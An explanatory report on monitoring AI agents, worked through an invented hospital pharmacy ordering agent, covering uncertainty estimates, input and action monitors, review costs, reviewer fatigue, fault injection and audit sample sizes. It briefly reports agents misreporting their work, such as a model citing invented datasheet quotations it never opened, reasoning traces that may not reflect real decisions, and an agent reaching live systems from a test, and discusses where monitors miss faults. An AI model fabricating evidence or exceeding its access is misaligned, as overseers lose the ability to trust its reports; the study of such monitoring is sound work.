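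Taking the highest uncertainty was the safest of the simple rules, but it had the worst overall score because it was usually too pessimistic. The tree did best. It used facts about the series, such as the share of images that agreed with the majority, and learned the error rate for each condition from data. This supports measuring error rates instead of relying on a fixed rule, though the conditions were favourable. The researchers added fog, dirt and other defects to the images artificially, used the same process for the calibration and test images, and left out the scope check.

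*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on numerical data, building wrappers for four small neural networks that identify types of white blood cell. The data came from samples from 100 donors, with about 65,000 measurements in each. For lymphocytes, taking the network's own answer into account, rather than only the input, improved a basic wrapper's Brier score from 0.00311 to 0.00286. Adding a measure of how densely the data points clustered improved it further, to 0.00279. Such additional measures didn't help for two other cell types.

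Including the answer improves the estimate only modestly, but the gain is relevant to the pharmacy because it comes from combining information about the input with information about what the model did. However, all the donors were healthy, and the researchers left out the scope check because every sample was within the intended scope. The study therefore doesn't show how the wrapper would perform on the blood of a patient with leukaemia.

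#### Where the wrappers fall short

Decision trees have sharp boundaries, so a small change in an input can change the estimate a lot. Gerber and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who is 14.9 metres from the camera in one image and 15.1 in the next. If the tree splits at 15 metres, the estimate can jump between the two images. In the pharmacy, a price's estimated reliability could drop sharply just after the price becomes 25 hours old. The researchers tested five smoother alternatives on simulated street scenes. All five reduced the jumps, and random forests, which average many trees, looked the most promising. But all five were slower and harder to interpret than a single tree, and they improved some parts of the Brier score while making others worse.

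The detection rate of the scope check is harder to estimate. Kläs and colleagues write that they know of no reasonable way to justify one for advanced scope checks. Engineers can measure how often such a check raises a false alarm on normal data, but to measure how often it misses something, they would need a representative sample of abnormal data. Kläs and colleagues recommend these checks as a last line of defence and consider it questionable to quantify their benefit. A detection rate is easier to justify for simple checks on a known boundary. For example, GPS will nearly always show that a car has left Germany.

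The SafeML method compares recent inputs with the training data and reports only whether they are too different. In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) later tried to turn this comparison into a usable number. They made batches of traffic-sign images with a growing share of corrupted ones, measured how far each batch was from the training data, and fitted a curve that converts this distance into an expected error rate. The result is a value between 0 and 1 that a wrapper could use as $u_2$.

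The curve depends on the corruptions the researchers chose, so it might fit other kinds of abnormal images poorly. The method also needs a batch of inputs to measure a distance. In a test on simulated driving data, the researchers' procedure required 140 samples. The pharmacy would therefore get about one estimate a night, which could show that the night as a whole was unusual but not which order was wrong.

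Measured failure rates also depend on whether people judged the past cases correctly. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a model that must miss a stop sign less than 0.2% of the time. If it is tested on 100,000 correctly labelled images, it must miss fewer than 149. If 0.1% of the labels could be wrong, and each wrong label might hide a failure, the limit falls to 64. Likewise, if the pharmacy's auditors misjudge 0.5% of the orders with two quiet signals, the true failure rate in that group could be 1.2% instead of 0.7%.

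### A two-layer framework for agents

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin adapted some of these ideas to agents in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (November 2025). They argue that agents and older AI systems share a basic problem: both keep encountering situations that developers didn't test. Their framework has two layers. The first checks each stream of incoming data for inputs unlike those the agent learned from. When it finds one, the second collects evidence about how the agent is handling the input, such as its written reasoning. A person then reviews the results from both layers and decides whether to let the agent continue.

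Their example is an agent that watches for leaks while a ship takes on liquid hydrogen. The first layer flags an unfamiliar pressure reading. The operator reads the agent's reasoning, sees that it recognised a possible early sign of a leak and acted cautiously, and lets it continue. The second layer is needed because an unfamiliar input isn't always a problem, and an agent is supposed to adapt to new situations.

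The framework is conceptual, and Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks extensive empirical validation. They also leave out failures in outside software, so the framework doesn't cover many of the faults described earlier, such as a truncated response or an expired login. The first layer relies on the kind of scope check whose miss rate is hard to measure. For the second layer, they warn that an agent's written reasoning may be plausible without reflecting how it reached its answer.

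The order of the layers is a further weakness, because nobody looks at the agent's behaviour until an input triggers an alert. An outdated stock figure of 140 packs would not trigger one, because it looks familiar. In the invented case, if the pharmacy examined an agent's actions only after an input flag, about 126 of the 290 wrong orders would go through unexamined. An action monitor that ran on every order would flag 64 of them. Running both layers all the time would catch more mistakes, but it would also raise more false alarms and give people more reasoning to read.

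### Accumulating evidence over time

A single weak signal may not justify stopping an agent, but the same signal repeated over many nights might. *Behavioural Self-Monitoring for Autonomous Earth Observation Agents* (Mousist, October 2026) introduced the Attribute Reliability Monitor, which keeps a running total of suspicion for each kind of answer a model gives. An overseer can then stop using one kind of answer and keep using the others.

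Mousist tested it on a model that estimates how much of a satellite's thermal image consists of water, cloud, land and three other classes. The monitor put the same question to the model in six different wordings and measured how much the answers disagreed. It then converted the disagreement into a z-score $z_t$, using clean images as the reference group, and updated a total for each class:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.25)$$

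When disagreement is at its normal level, the total falls back towards zero. If the z-score stays at 1.25, the total grows by 1 with each image and passes the alarm threshold of about 14.5 after 15 images, even though no single image was very unusual. Mousist chose the threshold from simulations with clean images so that the chance of any false alarm during the whole test would be 5%.

The test used 135 image patches. The model saw them clean and then five more times with increasing damage, either vertical bands or blur. The table shows the average error in percentage points and whether the monitor raised an alarm at any stage:

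| Class | Error, clean | Error, strongest bands | Alarm | Error, strongest blur | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 6.03 | 5.64 | No | 9.74 | Yes |
| Clouds | 12.82 | 14.99 | No | 13.41 | Yes |
| Ice or snow | 2.68 | 20.31 | Yes | 2.45 | Yes |
| Land | 18.34 | 25.06 | Yes | 19.85 | Yes |
| Cloud shadow | 4.82 | 6.53 | Yes | 5.32 | Yes |
| Cloud shadow over water | 0.69 | 0.66 | No | 0.70 | No |

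The error rose in nine of the twelve cases, and the monitor raised an alarm in seven of those nine. It missed a negligible rise of 0.01 points and a rise of more than 2 points for clouds. It also raised an alarm for ice and snow under blur, although the final error there was slightly lower than on clean images. The largest increase, for ice and snow with bands, triggered an alarm at the second of the five damage levels.

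This is encouraging for a method that works without the right answers, but the evidence is limited. The experiment used one small model, and the 135 patches overlap and come from only 15 scenes. Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that the model makes consistently, such as reading the same outdated stock figure every time.

Mousist's model only described images, so there was no action signal to combine with the disagreement. Neither this experiment nor the two-layer framework measures how well action signals, input signals, or the two combined predict an agent's mistakes. The improvement from 2.1% to 0.7% in the invented case follows from the assumed rates, and the improvement for a real agent could be larger or smaller.

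The pharmacy could still use a running total to notice a check that has stopped working. In the invented case, the input check normally flags about 19 of 150 orders a night, but only about 10 after the shared failure. If defects affected orders independently, the nightly count would have a standard deviation of about 4, so the new level would be 2.2 standard deviations below normal. A total that tracks decreases would then pass Mousist's threshold after eight nights. In practice it would probably take longer, because one bad table affects many orders at once and makes the nightly count vary more.

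## Deciding what people review and when they step in

When an order has a 12% chance of being wrong, the pharmacy can let it proceed, reread the data and recalculate the quantity, hold the order for a pharmacist, or stop the agent and undo what it has done. The choice depends on that probability, how serious a mistake would be, and how much work it takes to find one.

### When a review pays

A review is worth doing if the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss the review could avoid, exceeds the cost of the review:

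$$p \times L > C$$

Suppose only the input check flags the order for 360 packs of amoxicillin, because nobody has confirmed the stock figure in 41 hours. In the invented case of 10,000 orders, 12% of orders with this combination of signals were wrong, so $p$ is 0.12. If the shelf already holds 540 packs, about 150 of the surplus packs will expire, at a cost of £180, and storing and disposing of them will take £20 of staff time, so the avoidable loss $L$ is £200. A pharmacist needs ten minutes to count the shelf and check the order, which costs £8. The expected saving is 0.12 × £200 = £24, three times the cost of the review.

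This assumes that the pharmacist notices the mistake. If the pharmacist catches only a share $d$ of wrong orders, the expected saving is $p \times d \times L$, and the review is worth doing only if $d$ is above one third. A quicker review of the trace alone would probably be a waste of time, because the pharmacist wouldn't see what is on the shelf.

If neither check flags the order, the chance of an error is 0.7% and the expected saving from a review is £1.40, so the order should proceed. But a 0.7% chance justifies a review if the avoidable loss is above about £1,100. Five packs of a cancer medicine at £900 each cost £4,500, which is below the agent's spending limit. If the supplier doesn't accept returns and the packs would expire unused, the expected saving is £31.50. The pharmacy should therefore review this order even though neither check flagged it, and could let through a flagged order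 for £20 of bandages.

Some losses are hard to quantify, such as the harm to a patient who goes without insulin. For medicines like insulin, the hospital can set a very high $L$ or hold every doubtful order. It still needs a pharmacist's signature for morphine, whatever the result of the calculation.

The cost $C$ should also include any harm from delaying the order. If the supplier accepts cancellations until six in the morning, the agent can avoid the delay by ordering at once, and a pharmacist can review the order at half past five.

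The rule should also cover decisions not to order, which leave the pharmacist with no order to review. The pharmacy can still catch a mistaken decision if the input check flags the stock figure itself and someone counts the stock on the shelf. The 10,000 audited orders don't include these decisions, so the pharmacy would have to audit them separately to learn how often they are wrong.

### How many orders to review

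The same 10,000 orders, about 67 nights' worth, show how much work each review policy creates:

| Orders that people review | Reviews | Reviews a night | Wrong orders among them | Reviews for each additional wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the action monitor flags | 277 | 4 | 83 | 3 |
| Those either check flags | 1,486 | 22 | 228 | 8 |
| All orders | 10,000 | 150 | 290 | 137 |

Also reviewing the orders with input flags takes 1,209 more reviews and finds 145 more wrong orders. At £8 a review, each additional wrong order costs about £67 to find, which is worthwhile if a wrong order typically costs the hospital £200 but not if it costs £20. Reviewing the remaining 8,514 orders would cost about £1,100 for each wrong order found, so it is worthwhile only for the most expensive or essential medicines.

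The pharmacy may not have enough staff to do every review that is worth its cost. Twenty-two reviews take nearly four hours a night. If a pharmacist has only two hours, the software should rank the orders by $p \times L$ and send the top twelve for review. An order with a 12% chance of being wrong and a possible loss of £4,500 would then come before one with a 47% chance and a possible loss of £50.

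### Refreshing the data first

Most orders flagged by the input check are correct, so a pharmacist who reviews each one will spend a lot of time approving them. Repairing the data is often better. Software can fetch the latest price or add a delivery to the stock count, recalculate the order and run the checks again for a fraction of a penny.

Suppose an automatic refresh settles three quarters of the 1,209 orders that only the input check flags, at the same rate for right and wrong orders. A pharmacist would still need to review about 302 of them, plus the 277 that the action monitor flags. That makes 579 reviews, or about nine a night, instead of 1,486, and the pharmacy would still correct the same 228 wrong orders.

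This works only if software can read a better value from somewhere. Otherwise somebody has to count the stock on the shelf. One count can prevent mistakes on later nights too, so it may be worthwhile even when the order is cheap. If one faulty table has caused thirty flags, a pharmacist should get the table repaired rather than review thirty orders.

These would be reasonable defaults for the pharmacy:

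| Signals | Decision |
|---|---|
| Both checks ran and neither flagged the order | Proceed, unless a mistake would be very costly |
| Only the input check flagged it | Reread the data, recalculate and run both checks again; hold the order if a flag remains |
| Only the action monitor flagged it | Hold for a pharmacist |
| Both flagged it | Reread the data, then hold for a pharmacist |
| A check did not run | Run it again; if that fails, use the error rate measured for orders without that check |
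| Several orders have the same serious fault | Stop the agent and cancel its recent orders |

The last row concerns the agent rather than a single order. If three orders in a row are ten times too large, the next one probably will be too, and holding each order doesn't fix the cause. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, recommends that organisations decide in advance who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials or demand that it repeat its work. In the pharmacy, the pharmacist on duty at night should be able to suspend the agent's ordering account without finding a manager first.

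### What a reviewer should see

A complete trace is usually too long to review. Passi and Singh cite an experiment with Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. To find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east, the agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. Passi and Singh therefore want developers to select the information that lets a person recognise a failure in time to act on it.

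For the amoxicillin order, the pharmacist's screen could show this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Order 360 packs at £1.20, total £432 |
| Data behind it | Stock of 140 packs, last confirmed 41 hours ago (limit 10 hours); target of 500; price 17 hours old; no missing records |
| Reason for the flag | The stock figure is older than its limit |
| Checks that did not run | Comparison with delivery notes, because the delivery system was offline |
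| Choices | Count the shelf, change the quantity, approve or cancel |

The fourth row is the most useful here because it shows the pharmacist that a delivery may be missing from the stock figure, which is what has happened.

The software could instead show a single trust score of 88%, which is 100% minus the 12% chance of an error. The pharmacist could read it faster, and scores are useful for sorting a queue. But an order with the wrong pack size could also score 88%, so the pharmacist wouldn't know whether to count the stock on the shelf or read the packaging. The score also wouldn't show that a check didn't run.

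A short display reveals only the faults that its designers had in mind, so the reviewer also needs a way to open the records behind it. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers tested AI agents on routine analyses. One task was to work out from video data when a fruit fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs, because their movements should alternate when a fly walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong early in the analysis. But agents sometimes shifted every label by one video frame, because one programming language counts from zero and another from one. The plot could still look normal when this happened. Passi and Singh suggest letting people click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it.

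### Early experiments on data-quality labels

People who are shown that data is poor may not act on that information. Researchers tested this long before AI agents existed, when companies began collecting data from many sources in large databases.

In *The impact of data quality information on decision making*, Chengalur-Smith, Ballou and Pazer (1999) gave people either no information about the quality of their data, a two-level label, or a rating on a finer scale. They found that when the options were clearly different, the labels changed which one people preferred without reducing the group's level of agreement. In *The Impact of Experience and Time on the Use of Data Quality*, Fisher, Chengalur-Smith and Ballou (2003) found that people used data quality information more as they progressed from novice to professional. They recommended giving it to managers with no experience in the particular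 field.

A later experiment, reported by Price and Shanks (2011) in *The Impact of Data Quality Tags on Decision-Making Outcomes and Process*, did not confirm the effect on people's choices. Price and Shanks thought that participants in the earlier studies might have misunderstood the labels, because their only explanation was a word such as "reliability". They first interviewed nine people who made decisions from data at work. Most wanted a simple traffic light, with an explanation of what it meant and how it was worked out.

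Price and Shanks then asked 62 postgraduate students to choose a flat from a database of 100. About half of them saw a red light beside the commuting times, a label meaning that these figures were inaccurate. The software ranked the flats either by adding up scores for all the features a student had selected or by sorting on the most important feature first. The labels did not significantly change students' choices with either method. When the software added up scores, students who saw the labels took about 54% longer to decide than those who didn't.

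Only 2 of the 33 students who saw the labels ignored the commuting time because of its poor quality. Others said it was too important to leave out, the figures were probably not far off, or they could check the journey when they visited the flat. In a second study, 13 people thought aloud while making the same choice. Two of them repeatedly said they shouldn't rely on the commuting time, but used it anyway.

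The experiment doesn't prove that labels have no effect. Each of its four groups had only 14 to 17 people. With the first ranking method, the share who chose the most popular flat fell from 80% to 50% when labels were present. This drop could be due to chance, but a larger study might have found a real difference. The participants were also students choosing an imaginary flat, so they had little to lose.

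Their reasons are still relevant to the pharmacy. Many used the figure despite the warning because they had no better one. A pharmacist at the end of a long shift could do the same with "140 packs", even with a red light beside it. The pharmacist's screen should therefore make it easy to request a count, and the software should keep holding the order until somebody enters the new figure.

Some older evidence also supports showing where data came from. *The role of process metadata and data quality perceptions* (2006) linked information about how data had been processed to a more efficient decision process, and through that to better decisions. The study was exploratory and didn't test whether such information helps people catch mistakes.

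### How developers oversee agents

More recently, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, studied people who supervise agents as part of their job. They interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025, asking what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work. All but one used agents several times a week.

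The developers rarely watched their agents in real time, and most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning as it worked. Some noticed problems only because a run was taking unusually long. When one developer tried to correct an agent partway through a task, the correction didn't work, so the developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers watched so little because they had divided their work into small tasks, which the agents finished quickly.

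Much of the oversight happened earlier, when developers wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete and worked out plans with it. They then reviewed the result, more carefully when the code would become part of an existing product than when it was for a quick demonstration. This fits the review rule, since a mistake in a demonstration does little damage. Reviewing was hard because the developers hadn't written the code themselves, and after each correction they felt they had to review all of it again.

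To save time, they relied on four shortcuts. Each would have a weakness in the pharmacy:

| Shortcut | How it could fail in the pharmacy |
|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a record of what it did | The plan mentions the shelf column, but the agent reads another one |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the work is correct | The order matches the stock figure, but the figure is out of date |
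| Skimming the results and explanations | A missing ward doesn't stand out among 1,200 records |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | A pharmacist who doesn't know a new medicine accepts the wrong strength |

One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when they agreed. But if a table the agents read is outdated, comparing their outputs wouldn't reveal it, and neither would comparing repeated runs of one agent.

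Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. They recommend that companies explain an agent's settings and defaults, help users divide up tasks, and show the agent's intentions and proposed tests beside each code change.

The interviews are good evidence that these habits exist, but not of how common they are or how many mistakes they let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers described their own behaviour, and nobody checked their work. They also gave agents fairly small tasks. Someone who lets an agent work for a whole day might watch it more closely, or know even less about what it is doing.

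The pharmacy's safest option is to have the recorder hold doubtful orders until someone has looked at them, rather than depend on someone watching at two in the morning.

### Tired reviewers and the case for automation

The calculations so far treat the 22nd review of the night as equal in quality to the first. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that it probably isn't. People who have to approve one request after another stop paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues also believe that relying on agents for long periods erodes the skills people need to supervise them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge similarly argued in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the moments when it fails.

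The pharmacy's numbers help explain approval fatigue. If people review every order that either check flags, 85% of those orders are right, so a pharmacist who approves them all without reading will seldom be wrong. If people review only the orders that the action monitor flags, 70% are right, so the pharmacist finds a mistake more often and has more reason to stay alert.

A longer queue can therefore make oversight worse. Suppose a pharmacist with four reviews a night catches all 83 wrong orders that the action monitor flags. With 22 reviews a night, the pharmacist would have to catch at least 36% of the 228 wrong orders to do equally well. Nobody has measured what share a pharmacist would catch with an agent like this one.

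Mitchell and colleagues offer many remedies, several of which would suit the pharmacy:

- The pharmacist writes down the right quantity before seeing the agent's figure, which makes it harder to simply agree with 360.
- The software groups related orders so that the pharmacist can review them together.
- Software checks everything that doesn't require judgement.
- Pharmacists take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly work out orders without the agent.
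- The person who approves an order doesn't benefit from its approval.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring the reviewers. If review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, people may have stopped reading. Fast reviews can also mean that the pharmacist has become good at them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.

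The paper is a position paper with no new experiment, so it doesn't test whether its remedies help people catch agents' mistakes. The remedies are plausible, and some have support from other fields. Some of the paper's evidence comes from quite different activities, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Samir Passi is an author of this paper and the other two works from 2026, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between three separate groups.

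Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that people using a search engine judge the results it returns, while people using an agent have to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the new task, especially if software reduces the number of decisions they have to make.

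That is also the strongest argument for automating more of the review. Software applies the same checks to the hundredth order as to the first, and it can do so before the order goes out. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective at managing the risks of autonomous AI. One developer in the interviews said people could stop reading an agent's code altogether if they could guarantee that the tests were complete.

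That is hard to guarantee, as another case from the biology laboratory shows. The researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the accepted range and would have passed the benchmark. The researchers discovered the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

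Another automatic check could have caught this by counting the files in the calculation, but nobody knew to write it until someone had found the problem. The pharmacy should automate the arithmetic, price updates and comparison with delivery notes, because it already knows what correct answers to these look like. Pharmacists can then spend their time on sources that disagree, unusual demand and orders where a mistake would be expensive. When they find the same kind of mistake twice, they should ask for a rule that catches it, so that catching it no longer depends on someone being alert.

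## Testing whether the monitoring works

If a check hasn't flagged anything for a month, either nothing went wrong or the check doesn't work. The pharmacy can find out which by fault injection, which means planting faults in a copy of the system and recording what happens. This tests only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, so the pharmacy also has to audit real orders that no check flagged.

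### Planting the faults

The best faults to plant are ones that have already happened, such as the amoxicillin delivery that nobody entered in the stock table. Published collections are another source. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 agent projects on GitHub. Mismatched data formats caused 28.0% of them, and changes in software that the projects relied on caused 21.9%. But the collection includes only faults that people noticed, reported and resolved, so it probably contains too few silent failures.

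The copy needs a simulated supplier and its own passwords, so that the agent can't reach live systems from a test as PocketOS's did.

A test run with a fault should differ from a clean run only in that fault. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes software that records every tool response in a clean run, then reruns the agent with one of those responses changed. Developers can add a safeguard and repeat the run with exactly the same fault. For the weakest of the five agents tested in the paper, retrying failed calls raised the success rate for timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10. For outdated data, that agent's success rate stayed at 3 or 4 in 10 whatever the safeguard.

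Each faulty run should be compared with several clean runs, because an agent's behavior can vary between runs. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, comparison with a single clean run would have made three of the four faults look harmful, even though their effects were within normal variation.

The pharmacy plants an old stock count (140 packs of amoxicillin when the shelf holds 540), a missing ward (no records for ward 7) and a wrong drug label (morphine listed as ordinary). It plants each fault alone, then each pair, then all three. Mazumder and Lia tested only one fault at a time, but faults can affect each other. If ward 7 is the only ward short of morphine, removing its records means the agent orders no morphine and never uses the wrong label. Or an old morphine count may trigger a flag, and the pharmacist may correct the quantity without noticing that the order lacks a signature. The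 pharmacy should therefore score each fault separately and not treat a flag on the stock count as catching the wrong label.

### Following each fault through the run

For every planted fault, the pharmacy records whether it reached the agent, whether a check flagged it, whether it changed the agent's action, and whether anybody put the mistake right. Here are invented results for the three faults planted alone:

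| | Old stock count | Missing ward | Wrong drug label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with the fault | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fault reached the agent | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| A check flagged the fault | 80 | 95 | 12 |
| The agent's action changed | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Somebody put the mistake right | 70 | 38 | 9 |

Catching the wrong label requires a better check. The old stock count also shows a problem with the reviews, because ten flagged orders went through uncorrected.

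It also matters whether an agent saw contrary evidence before or after it relied on false data. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with an airline system that confirmed a reservation change without making it. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false confirmation. It had already seen the unchanged reservation in 17 of those runs, saw it only afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57. Only the 17 runs show an agent disregarding evidence it had. In the other 84, the agent didn't look in time, and software could fix that by rereading the reservation automatically.

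In 26 of the 27 runs in which the agent looked too late, it had stopped endorsing the false claim by the end, but that doesn't mean anyone had repaired the reservation. In the pharmacy, an order should count as corrected only if the supplier's system shows the correction, even if the agent has admitted the mistake.

The scoring method can hide most of a fault's effect. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compared 1,085 pairs of runs that differed only in one wrong value in the agent's first tool call, such as Manchester instead of London. The wrong value raised the error rate by 22 percentage points, from 52.4% to 74.5%, when a program scored the runs by recomputing the correct answers. The measured rise was only 2.5 points when a panel of three language models judged the same runs, because the panel's reference texts described the tasks without giving the answers.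 The pharmacy should therefore calculate the right order from the true stock in the copy rather than ask a model whether the agent's order looks reasonable.

### Measures and denominators

Four measures summarise the results:

| Measure | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Faults that the check flagged | All faults in the data or actions that the check is meant to examine |
| False-alarm rate | Sound items that the check flagged | All sound items that it examined |
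| Time to detection | Time from the agent reading the fault to the flag | All faults that reached the agent, with undetected ones recorded as "never" |
| Coverage | Items for which the check returned a result | All items that it was meant to examine |

Recall can change a lot with the denominator. Suppose 24 of the 60 runs in which the agent read the wrong drug label crashed before the end, and no check had flagged the label in any of them. The same 12 flags then give three figures:

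| Faults counted | Recall |
|---|---|
| All 100 planted faults | 12% |
| The 60 that reached the agent | 20% |
| The 36 that reached the agent in runs that finished | 33% |

For an action monitor, 20% is the right figure. It leaves out the 40 runs in which the agent never looked up morphine, because the agent's actions in those runs contained nothing to flag. It should still count the crashed runs, since the agent may have ordered morphine before the crash. For an input check that reads the whole drug register, the right figure is 12%, because the wrong label was in the register in every run.

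Published results depend on the same choice. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, a fault that made a tool unavailable took effect in only 71% of trials, because the agent didn't always call that tool. Agents noticed 91.2% of the faults that took effect, or about 65% of those planted. In Gurram's experiment, counting only the runs in which the tool calls worked doubles the effect of the wrong value to 44.7 points. Gurram treats that figure as descriptive, because the agent's behavior after the fault helped determine which runs were counted.

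The false-alarm rate, the share of sound inputs that are flagged, is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are false. In the invented case of 10,000 orders, the input check flagged 450 of the 9,000 sound inputs, a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also flagged 800 defective inputs, so 36% of its 1,250 flags were false. In a test with 100 defective and 100 sound inputs, the check would produce about 80 correct flags and 5 false ones, so only 6% of its flags would be false. That share is low because half the test inputs are defective, so it doesn't predict the share of false flags on a normal night.

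Average detection time can make monitoring look faster than it is, because it leaves out faults that were never detected. Suppose a pharmacy's agent places ten faulty orders at two in the morning, and the supplier accepts cancellations until six. Checks flag four of the orders within a minute and one after five hours, and never flag the other five. The average for the five detected faults is about an hour, well within the deadline, but the pharmacy could cancel only four of the ten orders. The share of faults caught before the deadline is a more useful measure than the average time.

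### Skipped steps in the record of tool calls

A record of tool calls can expose an agent that gives the right answer without doing the work. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) tested agents at the chipmaker Infineon that look up values in datasheets for electronic components. One model, Qwen, gave correct values along with invented quotations, although it had never opened a datasheet. A setting meant to keep its answers in a fixed format had stopped it from calling tools. Comparing the answers with the datasheets revealed nothing wrong, but a person discovered the problem by reading the record.

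Ye and Lin then wrote two rules for runs with correct answers. One flags a run in which the agent never navigated the datasheet. The other flags skipped verification, meaning that the agent navigated the datasheet but never searched its text or extracted a table, as it would need to do for a second look. To test the rules, the researchers withheld the relevant tools and supplied a correct value as the agent's answer:

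| Model | Planted faults flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 75 |
| GPT-5.1 | 32 of 32 | 0 of 75 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 21 of 21 | 0 of 57 |

Ye and Lin warn that their test guaranteed perfect recall, because they had removed exactly the tools whose absence the rules detect. The totals for GPT-5.1 and Qwen also leave out runs that didn't finish. If the researchers planted 50 faults in each model, as they did with Claude, counting all of them would lower recall to 64% for GPT-5.1 and 42% for Qwen. Leaving out unfinished runs is reasonable here, since they give no answer for anyone to rely on, but it would be a mistake in the pharmacy, where a crashed run may already have placed orders.

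The 207 clean runs are repeats of the same 25 lookups, so they aren't independent. Treating them as independent would put the upper bound on the false-alarm rate at 1.4%, but counting each lookup once raises it to about 11%.

The researchers also tested faults that the rules can't detect. Every tool still worked, but it returned either nothing or text from a different component's datasheet. In 100 such runs, Claude and GPT-5.1 usually declined to answer, but they answered eight times and were wrong each time. In the pharmacy, the equivalent fault would be an agent querying the right table and receiving last week's copy.

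In live use, neither rule has flagged anything in 126 jobs. This offers little reassurance, because the records cover only 17 of the jobs and the rules could have applied to only 14, so coverage was about 11%.

The pharmacy should ask someone who hasn't read its rules to design some of the planted faults, such as an old stock count in a file with today's date, so that the test isn't limited to faults the rules already cover. Panthi and Abdelfattah's learned contracts detected far fewer faults when tested this way.

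### Auditing orders that no check flagged

To estimate how many mistakes the checks miss in real use, the pharmacy needs a pharmacist to judge a random sample of orders that no check flagged, using evidence the checks didn't use. For an amoxicillin order, the pharmacist would count the packs on the shelf and adjust for any that have come in or gone out since the order. Planted faults can't provide this estimate because nobody knows how closely they resemble real mistakes.

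Some audits can target expensive or unusual orders, but the pharmacy can't use those to estimate the overall rate of faulty cases. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends choosing a portion of audits at random so that auditors can track trends. A small number of random audits is enough to find a common problem. If a quarter of all cases are faulty, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one faulty case.

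It takes far more audits to support a claim that mistakes are rare. The number needed, if the auditors find no mistakes, comes from the same calculation as for the drug catalogue, which *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) solves for the sample size:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln(1/(1-\varepsilon))}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the highest error rate the claim allows, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of passing the audit when the true rate is higher. With $\delta$ at 5% and ten minutes for each audit, the pharmacy would need:

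| Claimed maximum share of unflagged orders that are wrong | Audits without a mistake | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 100 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 hours |

In the invented case, 62 of the 8,514 unflagged orders are wrong, or 0.7%. A claim of "at most 1%" would be true, but 299 audits would find about two wrong orders on average and would have only an 11% chance of finding none. If the sample contains two wrong orders, the pharmacy needs 628 audits to support the claim. It should choose the number of audits in advance, because auditing until the result looks good makes the claim unreliable.

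The miss rate is the share of wrong orders that the checks fail to flag. The checks missed 62 of the 290 wrong orders, so the miss rate is 21% and recall is 79%. The audit measures the share of unflagged orders that are wrong, so to calculate a miss rate from it, the pharmacy also has to count the wrong orders that the checks caught. If an audit of 299 unflagged orders finds no mistake, up to 1% of the 8,514 unflagged orders, or about 85, could still be wrong. Since the checks caught 228, recall is then at least 228 ÷ (228 + 85), or 73%. To support a miss rate of at most 10%, the pharmacy would need to audit about 1,000 unflagged orders without finding a mistake.

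These calculations assume that the auditor recognises every wrong order. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), models failed to flag 57 of 110 defective cases in any of twenty readings. For 44 of those 57, two raters agreed that the written specification didn't settle the correct value, so more readings wouldn't necessarily help. The pharmacy should therefore write down what counts as a wrong order before the audit begins, for example whether 370 packs is acceptable when the target calls for 360.

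An audit also can't support claims about cases outside its sample. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) describes a monitoring program that returns "cannot determine" when a required group is missing from the data. If the pharmacy's sample contained no insulin orders, "cannot determine" would be the right answer for insulin. The sample should also include medicines the agent decided not to order.

### When to test again

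A change to the system can make earlier results obsolete:

| Change | What could go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The agent calls tools differently or overlooks different faults | All planted faults and clean runs |
| Changed tool | A response loses a field or reports an error as a success | Faults in that tool's responses, and clean runs |
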